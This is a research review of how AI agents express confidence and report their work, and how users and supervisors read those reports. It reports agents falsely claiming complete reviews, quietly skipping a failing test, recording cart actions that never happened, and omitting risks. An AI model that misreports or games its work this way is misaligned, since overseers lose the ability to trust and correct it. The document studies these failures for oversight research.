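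Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest versions gave only a verdict, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Across the three models, confidence rose with each increase in length, but the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare verdicts. People may therefore trust an agent more when it writes a fuller account of its work, even if the account doesn't help them judge whether the work is correct.

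### Matching the words to the confidence

As a remedy, Steyvers and colleagues propose having the system word each answer according to its own confidence. For GPT-3.5, answers with a confidence of 0.65 or less received "I am not sure", those above 0.65 and up to 0.75 "I am somewhat sure", and those above 0.75 "I am sure". With this wording, both gaps narrowed for all three models. For GPT-4o mini, readers' confidence had a lower calibration error than the model's own probabilities.

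Participants saw the three levels of certainty regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers later discarded the ratings in which the two didn't match, so nobody used a system that worked this way. The researchers also picked the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5 had an AUC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203, which is worse than at the best cut-offs but better than with default wording. Another 81 people read default explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure, and the benefits were similar. A live system might do better, because its users could learn that its expressions of doubt are informative.

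Matched wording improved participants' judgments but not the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know the right one. The warning is more useful to a user who can look something up or run a test.

Asking a model to sound unsure can also make it invent reasons for doubt. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer is that they then have the same velocity. When prompted to explain why it was unsure of this answer, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", although carts that are stuck together must move in the same direction. In a shorter version of the explanation, it ended by endorsing a different answer. Adding a phrase about confidence without asking for a new explanation would avoid this problem.

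### Three places where confidence goes astray

Suppose a reader is 90% sure of an answer, but the model gets answers of that kind right only half the time. The model may have assigned the answer a probability of 0.9 and conveyed this accurately. It may have assigned 0.5 but written "certainly". Or it may have assigned 0.5 and written "quite possibly", which the reader took to mean 90%. The reader is equally wrong in each case, but the remedies differ. In the first case there is no perception gap, because the reader adopted the model's own mistaken probability. There was likewise no gap when an agent pushed its work to the wrong place and reported "Done", because the report matched its own assessment.

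### When the model's own probability is wrong

The most detailed recent comparison comes from Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. They tested 23 versions of open-weight models on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin. They measured confidence in four ways:

- the token probability of the chosen letter
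- the share of ten attempts that gave the same letter
- a phrase expressing the model's certainty or doubt, such as "possibly c", converted to a probability using human ratings
- a percentage that the model wrote next to its answer

Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between attempts, phrases about confidence, and written percentages. However, the average expected calibration error of token probabilities depended on the prompt: it was 0.11 when the model wrote only a letter, but 0.28 when it followed examples that paired a letter with a phrase about confidence. Calibration was better in English than in every other language except French, where the difference wasn't statistically reliable. Differences in accuracy did not fully explain the advantage of English.

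The advantage of token probabilities disappeared when five of the models had to answer in their own words. The average probability of the words in an answer had an ECE of 0.537, against 0.490 for phrases, and an AUC of 0.554. Terranova and colleagues attribute this partly to fluency, since common words receive high probabilities whether or not the answer is true. Most questions people ask an assistant need an answer in words, so matching the wording to this kind of probability would tell users little about whether the answer is correct.

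Models also seem to favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident, and their confidence was less well calibrated, when an answer was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. The paper proposes putting the answer in the user's message before asking the model how likely it is to be right. This suggests caution about asking an agent in the same conversation whether it is sure of its work.

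### When the words do not express the probability

In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues report in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer. These results alone do not show whether the model had any indication that it was wrong.

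Tao and colleagues provide better evidence. They gave ten models difficult factual questions from the SimpleQA test and used a small model trained on human ratings to estimate how confident each reply would sound to a person. When GPT-5 answered in its usual way, the confidence expressed in its wording had an AUC of 0.504, so it carried almost no information about which answers were right. When the prompt asked for its confidence as a percentage, the AUC was 0.723. GPT-5 could partly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but its usual wording didn't show this.

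Telling ten models to express doubt when unsure lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of all of them, but by very different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4's ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.196, and its AUC rose from 0.616 to 0.818. GPT-5's ECE fell only from 0.471 to 0.467.

A model that expresses doubt may still use the words in unusual ways. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human ratings of 115 expressions of certainty from earlier psychological research. They prompted GPT-4o to use such expressions when answering science exam questions, and fitted a value to each expression based on whether the answers containing it were right.

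| Expression | Human value | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

A person would trust an answer marked "very likely" more than one marked "I think". Duan and colleagues tested whether the confidence people attach to such phrases could separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and it did better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set they tried. The exception was GPT-4o on one set of school mathematics problems, where the AUC was 0.41 and 0.5 is chance. Answers marked "I think" deserved more trust there than those marked "very likely", so a reader who interpreted the phrases as people normally do would have tended to prefer the wrong answers.

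Individual fitted values deserve little weight. "Likely" had a fitted value of 0.00, which would mean that GPT-4o was essentially always wrong when it used the word. More plausibly, it rarely used the word. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all received exactly the same value, which also suggests that there was little data.

Ulmer and colleagues trace much of this problem to training. Developers commonly train assistants with a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. In research they review, reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave negative scores to statements containing doubt. Such scores reward a model for leaving doubt out. Ulmer and colleagues also found that the social setting changes how models express confidence. When they asked six commercial models the same trivia questions but varied the supposed relationship,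 for example an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator, the models' calibration changed drastically.

### When the reader takes the words differently

Finally, a model may use a word consistently while people understand it to mean something else. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to rate 11 expressions of probability from 0 to 100 and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the expressions in between, the models tended to give higher numbers than people. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at 37.

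If a model tells a patient that side effects are "unlikely", the patient may therefore imagine a lower probability than the one the model assigns to the word. The shift was about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues consider that difference only suggestive. The figure for "possible" also depends on which human ratings serve as the baseline. The ratings that Duan and colleagues compiled put the word at 46, which removes most of the gap.

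These results are compatible with those for GPT-4o, because a model can define a word such as "likely" sensibly and still use it for answers that are right less often than the word implies. When asked what such words mean, models give slightly higher numbers than people do. The GPT-4o study examined how the model uses these words, and its answers were right much less often than people would expect from "very likely".

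Some models don't match words to numbers consistently. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original on average. Llama 3 8B's was off by 28 points, which is worse than always answering 50.

Readers also differ in how much confidence they read into the same phrase. Terranova and colleagues showed native speakers 80 model-written answers in each of the seven languages and asked for the lowest and highest probability that the model seemed to assign to its answer. A typical reader gave a range 22 to 29 points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into doubtful phrases than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read less into confident ones. With only seven to ten usable raters per language, these are at best hints about national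 habits. But even within a language, the ranges for 11% of the phrases fell into groups that didn't overlap, as with "I guess d" among English speakers.

The meaning of a confidence word also depends on the subject. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even when the two were equally common. A fixed dictionary of confidence words can't correct for this. In speech, intonation may also change the meaning.

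### Would numbers do better than words?

Giving a percentage solves most of the problem on the reader's side, because "70%" leaves less room for interpretation than "probably". Studies of human conversation also tend to find that people prefer to receive numbers, even though they prefer to give words. But some people find probabilities hard to use, and a precise figure may suggest a calculation that never took place.

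The bigger difficulty is that a user can understand the model's percentage perfectly and still be misled, because the number itself may be unreliable. In the seven-language study, written percentages were the worst calibrated of the four measures. Models favoured multiples of five, and sometimes gave a confidence below 25% on questions with four options, where a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

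That result comes from multiple-choice questions and from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Tao and colleagues' results on SimpleQA, which include larger models, are mixed. Seven of the ten models were better calibrated when told to express doubt in words than when they gave percentages. For Claude Sonnet 4, the ECE was 0.196 with words and 0.495 with percentages. GPT-5 did better with percentages, at 0.431 against 0.467 with words, but a calibration error of 0.431 means the stated figure was off by about 43 points on average. On AUC, words and percentages were about even across the ten models.

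Training can make the confidence a model expresses a better guide to whether its answer is right. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), only 24% of the answers the model gave with a confidence of at least 0.7 were right before it was trained for calibration, compared with 78% afterwards. Tao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to word its answers more confidently the more its repeated attempts agreed. On one set of questions, the AUC of its wording, which measures how well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.50 to 0.73. Its ECE, the average gap between expressed confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.44 to 0.28 on those questions but hardly changed on SimpleQA.

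The quality of the underlying estimate therefore matters more than whether it is expressed in words or numbers. Software could compute the estimate instead of relying on what the model writes. It could use token probabilities when the answer is a single choice, or agreement between repeated attempts when it isn't, and then display the result as a percentage or a matching phrase. Repeated attempts take more computation, and they are impractical for an agent when each attempt takes an hour or changes real files.

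A work report also differs from an answer to a trivia question because it can mix recorded facts with judgments. "The test suite runs cleanly" is a claim about something on record, and the test output is better evidence for it than any confidence percentage. "This fixes the cause of the crash" is a judgment, so a well-calibrated estimate could help the developer. The two sentences can appear side by side in the same confident tone, leaving the developer unable to tell which one the agent has checked.

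## What does the user of a text agent see of its work, and do they read it correctly?

A developer who doubts a sentence in a work report can look at whatever part of the underlying work the interface shows. Most interfaces leave out much of what the model had in its context.

### The layers of a turn

An agent's turn runs from the user's request to the final answer. Its layers look roughly like this to the user and to the agent, though products differ.

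| Layer | In the model's context | On the user's screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Rules from the product's developer, sometimes with reminders during the task | Usually nothing |
| Reasoning trace | The full text | Nothing, or a summary |
| Tool calls | Every command or click in full | A line for each, often folded into groups |
| Tool output | Error messages, file contents, web pages | Nothing, a few lines, or a screenshot |
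| Progress messages | Every note the model wrote | Live updates that may fold away later, or nothing |
| Final answer | The characters the model wrote | The same characters after formatting |

An agent can also receive instructions partway through a task. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for programmers building on one of the company's Claude models, describes how to add a reminder after each batch of tool results. The user did not write the reminder and normally can't see it, but it may affect what the model does next.

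The reasoning trace is the most restricted layer. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. Software can request a summary, which is off by default on Anthropic's newer models. A second model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. A user who asks about "the third point in your thinking" may therefore be referring to a point that exists only in the summary.

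Some interfaces show a lot of the tool calls and their output. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser, lists its plan and each action, shows the browser live and saves screenshots the user can open from the list. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues used it to study how well people check an agent's work in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Other products show far less. A sample note in Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 tells the model that the user's terminal shows "at most a few lines" of a command's output.

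Progress messages may not reach the user. Anthropic's API returns the short notes Fable 5.1 writes between tool calls with their text blank unless the software requests it, so the model may write updates that nobody receives. One sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a similar guide to that company's current models, is written for an interface that shows the messages during the work but collapses them once the final answer appears.

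Sometimes the user can see more of the conversation than the model can. When a conversation grows too long, software may replace the model's copy with a summary. Anthropic warns that summaries made by the programmer's own software can drop constraints, decisions or exact details. A user who wrote "don't touch the billing code" may still be able to scroll up to that message when it is no longer in the model's context.

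### Where models misjudge what the user has seen

These guides also list model habits that programmers may need to correct, several of which involve misjudging the reader. OpenAI warns that on longer tasks GPT-6.2 can carry shorthand from its reasoning, or from other agents, into its final answer. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, which covers the model before Fable 5.1, describes text made hard to follow by arrow-chain shorthand and "references to thinking the user never saw". If a product hides tool output, Fable 5.1 may run a command to "show" the user output they can't see.

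In the date-parser exchange, a final message with these faults might read "Kept the attempt-2 shim, TZ case parked." The developer never saw attempt 2 and can't know that "parked" means the agent set a failing test to be skipped. Someone comparing the message with the execution log might conclude that nothing was missing, because the message mentions the test, but the developer would still not know about the failure.

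An agent that runs a command to show the user its output makes a clearer perspective error than one that writes in shorthand, because the command helps the user only if they can see the output. With shorthand, the model may have misjudged what the reader knows, or it may just have continued in the style of the preceding text.

Most of the recommended remedies involve telling the model what the user has seen and knows. OpenAI's sample prompt tells the model to treat the final answer as "the user's first look at your work". Anthropic's tells it that "the vocabulary you built up while working is yours, not theirs". The sample note for hidden tool output tells the model that only it can see the output and that anything the user needs must go in the reply. Agents normally lack a record of what the user has seen, and this note is a simple version of one.

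Neither company says how often these habits occur or how much the prompts reduce them. The habits are probably real, since a developer has little reason to invent faults in its own product. Telling the model to avoid them may not be enough, because many of the role-playing models broke boundaries that they could state correctly. Unexplained jargon may be less of a problem in the newer Claude model. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's writing as having little of it, although the model's final message sometimes covers only the last step of a long task.

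Another approach is to give the user and the agent the same text. Anthropic suggests a tool that shows the user whatever the model passes to it, word for word, while the task is still running. But the model has to call the tool, and Fable 5 rarely does unless instructed to.

### When the same characters look different

Even the final answer may look different to the user than the model's text implies, because the model writes characters and the user's device controls how they appear. Emoji are the best-studied example. Unicode, the international standard for text characters, gives each emoji a code and a name, but companies such as Apple and Google draw their own pictures.

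In *"Blissfully happy" or "ready to fight"* (2016), Miller, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues surveyed 304 people in the United States about 22 popular emoji of faces and people, each as drawn on five phone platforms. Participants described the emoji and rated their sentiment from −5 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). The title comes from descriptions of "grinning face with smiling eyes", which looked blissfully happy to people in Google's version and ready to fight in Apple's. On average, one person's rating of Apple's version differed by more than 4.7 points from another person's rating of any of the other four.

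Few emoji differed that much. Across all the emoji, two people's ratings differed by an average of 2.03 points when they saw different companies' drawings and 1.86 points when they saw the same one. Most of the disagreement was therefore an interpretation difference, and the access difference added little. Two people looking at the same picture disagreed 25% of the time about whether it was positive, neutral or negative.

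The participants saw each emoji without a message around it. A follow-up study found little evidence that a surrounding message makes the meaning clearer, according to Miller Hillberg, Levonian and colleagues (2018) in *What I See is What You Don't Get*. They surveyed 710 Twitter users who had recently posted an emoji and showed them how one of their tweets looked on other devices. At least 25% hadn't known that their emoji could look different to their followers, and 20% said they would have edited the tweet or not sent it.

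Companies still draw some emoji differently. *Data interference* (2025) gives the example of the police officer and detective emoji, whose apparent gender varies between platforms, and notes that research on the effects is limited. The surveys concern messages between people, so they don't show how often a model's emoji mislead anyone.

Formatting errors can do more damage to an agent's work. Language models usually format text with Markdown, a system of plain characters that software turns into headings, lists and boxes of code. For example, a line of three backticks opens a code box and another closes it. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested what happens when a model has to put one code box inside another.

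One of the prompts came from a public log of real conversations. It asked for a four-slide presentation about bit masks, a programming technique, as a Markdown file. Claude Opus 4.5 put the whole file in a code box and used the same three backticks for the code examples inside it. Under the standard Markdown rules, the line that should have closed the first example closed the outer box instead, and the rest of the file appeared outside the box as ordinary headings and bullet points. The page still looked like a plausible presentation, so the user had no sign that anything was wrong. But a program that extracted the contents of the box would have saved only about half of the slides.

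In tests designed to provoke this kind of failure, 38.0% of the answers from nine models had the right content but a faulty box structure. Lee and Kang selected 248 requests from real conversations because they called for a Markdown document likely to contain code, and sixteen models got the structure wrong in only 1.97% of their answers to these. The rate was 17.5% when a model had put its whole answer in a code box unprompted, as in the slide example, and 0.77% when it hadn't. These figures count violations of the Markdown standard, but some chat windows display faulty answers acceptably.

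Lee and Kang also measured whether it helps to warn a model about how software will treat its text. Such warnings can help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the model. When required to put the whole answer in a box, Claude Opus 4.5 got the structure wrong 99.6% of the time, but only 21.3% of the time in tests that included warnings. GLM-4.7's error rate went from 98.0% to 97.4%.

### Does showing more of the work help?

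If users miss things because the interface hides them, showing more should help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

The first study used the standard display, with its full list of actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, but only three participants noticed. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and some had doubts they didn't pursue. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

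For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether the agent's answers were correct.

| Summary | What it emphasised | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy overall | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | The order of the agent's actions | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | An explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
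| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether each step worked. The specification drew attention to what the agent had assumed or failed to find. However, each format had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

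The third study added the checklist to the full record, with links between each requirement and the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Standard display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
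| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

Participants made two more correct judgments out of 48 with the new display, but the published averages imply that they caught no more errors. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference came from two correct answers that they rejected with the standard display, while nobody rejected a correct answer with the new one. The new display helped people catch errors faster, but they were also more confident when they missed one.

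The rise in confidence after a missed error is based on 11 judgments per display, and its confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one. Accuracy might also differ more between displays in everyday use. Participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference.

*HANSEL* (2026), a second project, had slightly more encouraging results. It tests a tool that extracts evidence for a web agent's answer so that users can check the answer afterwards. People submitted the right answer in 82.1% of trials with the tool and 75.0% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tool did make checking more efficient. When the agent had been wrong, people using the tool still submitted a wrong answer about a third of the time.

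### Inaccurate traces and misread traces

Someone can get a false impression from a record because the record is wrong or because they misread it. Both happened with Magentic-UI. One participant ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent recorded adding three items to the cart, and the participant read this correctly and believed it, but the cart held only two. With the estimated aquarium price, the information was available, since some participants noticed it, but the others overlooked it.

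Changing the layout can help with the aquarium price but not with the pizza order, where the software would have to check the cart itself instead of relying on the agent's account. A clearer layout may even make a false record more convincing. In the third study, a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent wrote that it had met the requirement, even if this was false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to participants' misplaced confidence.

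It is harder to tell whether a reasoning trace is accurate. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer, and no cart or execution log records that. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) note in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* that other studies have found reasoning texts that didn't match the model's final answer. Their experiment tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones.

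Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved 15 simple maths problems. To test whether one sentence in a model's text had influenced a later one, researchers deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else before the later one, and had the model write the later one again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 questions, picking the one sentence out of four that had influenced a later one.

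Participants chose the correct answer 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best score was 48%. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time. People who took longer over a question or who used AI more often did no better.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Participants had to say which earlier sentence led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model wrote something beginning "So first, maybe I should find". The sentence that repeats the details of the problem, including the 60 metres, is a natural choice but incorrect.

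This example also shows how narrow the test is. The original problem gave the length of a sprint, so the model still had that information after the repetition was removed. A sentence can therefore count as having no influence just because its content appears elsewhere, while a filler phrase counts as influential if removing it changes what the model does next. Someone could follow James's arithmetic perfectly and still fail the question. The experiment is good evidence that people can't work out from a trace how its sentences affected one another, but it doesn't show that they would miss a mistake in the solution.

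Participants were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's texts but 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's. The second figure is below chance, which suggests that people had consistent but wrong intuitions about what mattered in Qwen's reasoning.

The traces in this experiment were the actual text that the models had produced and built on, but participants misjudged how the models had used it. An unfaithful trace would mislead even someone who read it correctly, because it would omit or misstate what determined the answer. Training people to read traces more carefully could at best reduce misreading, and would not help when the trace itself is unfaithful.

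Levy and colleagues were able to test raw traces because the models were open-weight. Someone using Claude sees at most a summary of the trace. That summary may misrepresent even a faithful trace, and the user can't compare the two.

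## How much of an agent's work can a supervisor learn from its reports?

A supervisor who gives an agent a long task rarely watches it work. They come back to a report and use it to decide whether to accept the result, inspect it or send the agent back to work. The report may be all they read before deciding, because most interfaces show only part of the record of the agent's work, and reading even that part takes time.

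### Why supervisors depend on the report

The report often has later readers too. As Yang and colleagues note, an agent that resumes a long task in a new session relies on notes from earlier sessions, so a mistake in a report can carry over into later work.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that a coding agent's reports differ from the displays of older kinds of automation. A designer decided what a plant operator's instruments would show, and theories of when people should trust automation assume a display of this kind. A coding agent writes its own account of its work, using the same model that did the work, and nobody has decided in advance what the account will contain.

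### Omissions and false statements

A report can mislead by stating something false or by leaving something out. If the agent that skipped a test had written "All 42 tests pass", the developer could have discovered that this was false by running the tests. If it had written only "The parser accepts the new format", that might have been true, but the developer would have had no particular reason to look for a skipped test.

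Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, counted both kinds of error. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service, and to explain how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had entered the agent's context.

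Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 reviews. The table shows what they told the user in those cases.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
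| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Some models mostly claimed falsely that their review was complete, while others mostly didn't mention that it was incomplete. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

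### Asking the same questions of the reports and the full record

Whether an agent opened every file is only one fact about its work. In October 2026 Xu and colleagues published CTXGAP, a method for estimating how much of everything on record a reader can learn from the reports. It works in five steps:

1. An agent repairs a fault in an open-source Python project. It follows four instructions in turn: investigate without editing, implement a fix, run tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. The researchers save the record after each instruction. In the main study, 37 tasks produced 148 of these checkpoints.
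2. A language model lists facts from the record, such as a failed attempt, a risk or a decision, and rates their importance from 1 to 3. A rating of 3 means that a user who lacked the fact might give different instructions or judge the work differently, and 2 means that it helps to explain progress. The method drops facts rated 1.
3. The model turns a sample of the remaining facts into questions with reference answers.
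4. The same model, without seeing the reference answers, answers each question from the user's instructions and all the agent's reports so far. Separately, it answers the same question from the full record, which includes the agent's reasoning, commands and tool output. It makes three attempts each time.
5. The model then grades each answer against the reference, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 otherwise.

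Xu and colleagues dropped 56 of the 4,855 questions, because the task description alone gave the whole answer or because even the full record didn't yield one. For the remaining 4,799, the gap is

Gap = Acc(T) − Acc(U)

where Acc(T) is the average score with the full record and Acc(U) is the average score with the reports. Both averages are weighted by w = N/n, where N is the number of eligible facts of one kind at a checkpoint and n is the number of questions about them. If a checkpoint has twelve failures on record and the sample includes questions about four of them, each of those questions counts three times.

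The score was 92.7% with the full record and 52.0% with the reports, a gap of 40.7 points. Xu and colleagues also tried other amounts of material.

| What the reader received | Average length in characters | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full record without the agent's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
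| The full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The first row most closely represents a supervisor who reads only the final message. Its figure is low partly because many questions concern earlier stages of the work. Reading everything in the terminal closes about half the gap between the reports and the full record, but it means reading four times as much text.

Copies of the agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, but a supervisor who has never heard of a problem can't ask about it.

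The gap also appears after successful work. Hidden tests confirmed that the agents had fixed the fault in 30 of the 37 tasks. At the final checkpoint of those tasks, after the user had explicitly asked the agent to assess the remaining risk, the score was 57.1% with the reports and 91.9% with the full record.

### A risk that stayed in the record

One task involved Django, a framework for building websites. Django stores a code derived from the user's password in each login session. If the user changes the password on one device, the code in another device's session no longer matches, and Django logs that device out.

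The agent's fix made Django call an additional method whenever the codes didn't match. Some websites define their own type of user account without this method, and those sites would return a server error (HTTP 500) where they used to log the person out. In its analysis, the agent found that this could happen after a change to the site's secret key, which is rare, but also after any ordinary password change.

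For the CTXGAP question, the reader had to explain why the risk was wider than the agent had first believed. It answered correctly all three times with the full record. With the reports, which didn't convey that a password change could cause the error, it gave one wrong answer and twice said that it didn't know. A supervisor deciding whether to release the fix would probably want to know about the password change, but the study doesn't show that anyone made a bad decision without that information.

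CTXGAP tested only language models as readers, with no human supervisors. A developer might learn less than a model from the same text by skimming it, or more by knowing the project. One model also chose the facts, wrote the questions and answered them, which may favour details that only a model would ask about. However, a separate version in which DeepSeek, another language model, did every step still found a gap of 39.8 points. Two people also graded a sample of the answers, and their grades gave a gap of 40.5 points, against 41.0 from the model's grades. The 37 tasks were easier than the full set of 76 they came from, which had a gap of 43.8 points.

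### Mentioned, but without enough detail

Reports often mentioned the facts that readers failed to recover, but with too little detail to answer the question. Two annotators examined 195 of these facts. One estimated that reports gave too little detail in 55% of the weighted total and didn't mention the fact at all in 42%. The other estimated 59% and 34%. The samples are too small to establish that reports mentioned most of the missing facts.

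In another Django task, the agent wrote two scripts to test its fix. One stood in for psql, a database program, and printed the settings it received. The other ran Django's database command with and without a password. The reports mentioned testing with a "fake psql" but didn't identify the two scripts or explain what each one did. When asked for this information, the reader of the reports failed all three times.

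When Xu and colleagues added a related mention of such facts to the reports for 99 of these questions, scores didn't improve. Scores rose by 19 points when they added evidence from the record. They knew the answers when they picked this evidence, and some of it repeated the answer's wording. Without the closest matches, scores still rose by 14 points.

### The case for leaving things out

One can object that a report is supposed to leave out most of what happened. A supervisor who wanted every detail could read the log, and few supervisors need to know the name of a test script. Many omitted failures are also harmless because the agent has already dealt with them. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Describing every such error in a report would make the ones that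 still matter harder to find.

Good editing does not seem to explain the gap, because the gap is only slightly smaller for the facts a supervisor needs. Xu and colleagues asked two language models to label 200 of the questions by whether the answer would help a supervisor judge progress or risk, or decide what to do next. On the 125 questions that both labelled relevant, the score was 55.3% with the reports and 91.4% with the full record, a gap of 36.1 points.

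The reports seemed to cover relevant facts better than irrelevant ones, though this is uncertain. Readers of the reports scored about 37% on questions that either model labelled irrelevant. After an adjustment to match the mix of questions in the whole study, the gap was still smaller for relevant facts under one model's labels, but slightly larger under the other's.

The gap was still 36.9 points on the 74 questions that two models agreed could be answered without exact names or commands, so the need for those details doesn't explain it either.

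These results weaken the objection, but they rely on models' opinions of what supervisors need. A better test is whether an omitted fact would change what a supervisor does. Xu and colleagues had a language model act as the supervisor and write the next instruction to the agent. Adding an omitted fact to the reports changed the instruction in 72% of cases, and repeating a fact already in the reports changed it in 53%. The difference suggests that omitted facts matter, but the instruction often changed even when the model received no new information. In a manual check of seven new instructions, only one was explicitly about the added fact.

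### What better reports achieved

Xu and colleagues tested whether agents could have conveyed more in reports of the same length. A model with access to the full record rewrote the reports from 129 checkpoints, keeping their total length about the same. The score rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. The original reports score higher here than in the main study because this comparison used a selected subset of checkpoints and a different average. A second rewrite, which focused on the kinds of facts that reports often leave out, scored 75.7%, so the extra guidance made almost no difference.

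These gains show that the original reports used their space inefficiently, but not that an agent would write the better version if asked. A simple request for a summary made very little difference. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the original reports and added one of four kinds of summary.

| Summary added to the reports | Typical length of the summary in characters | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
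| None | – | 51.2% |
| An ordinary progress summary | 1,573 | 51.8% |
| A summary with fixed headings | 3,184 | 59.7% |
| A summary focused on commonly omitted facts, kept short | 1,461 | 56.4% |
| The same, without the length limit | 5,694 | 68.6% |

The focused summaries covered failures, facts about the code, progress and the state of the computing environment. Focus alone raised the score by about five points over an ordinary summary. Most of the improvement came with longer text, so a supervisor would have to read almost 6,000 more characters to get it.

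### How reports describe an agent's actions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied real work instead of set tasks. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to share. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, mostly from Anthropic's Claude Code. They compared the agent's final message in each session with the execution log and calculated

Omission = 1 − (actions that the report refers to / all actions in the log)

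Omission averaged 0.906, so a report referred to about one action in eleven. That share is much lower than the 52.0% in CTXGAP because it counts every action, however trivial, while CTXGAP covers selected facts. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report contained four claims, so some omission is unavoidable by this measure, and most of it is probably harmless.

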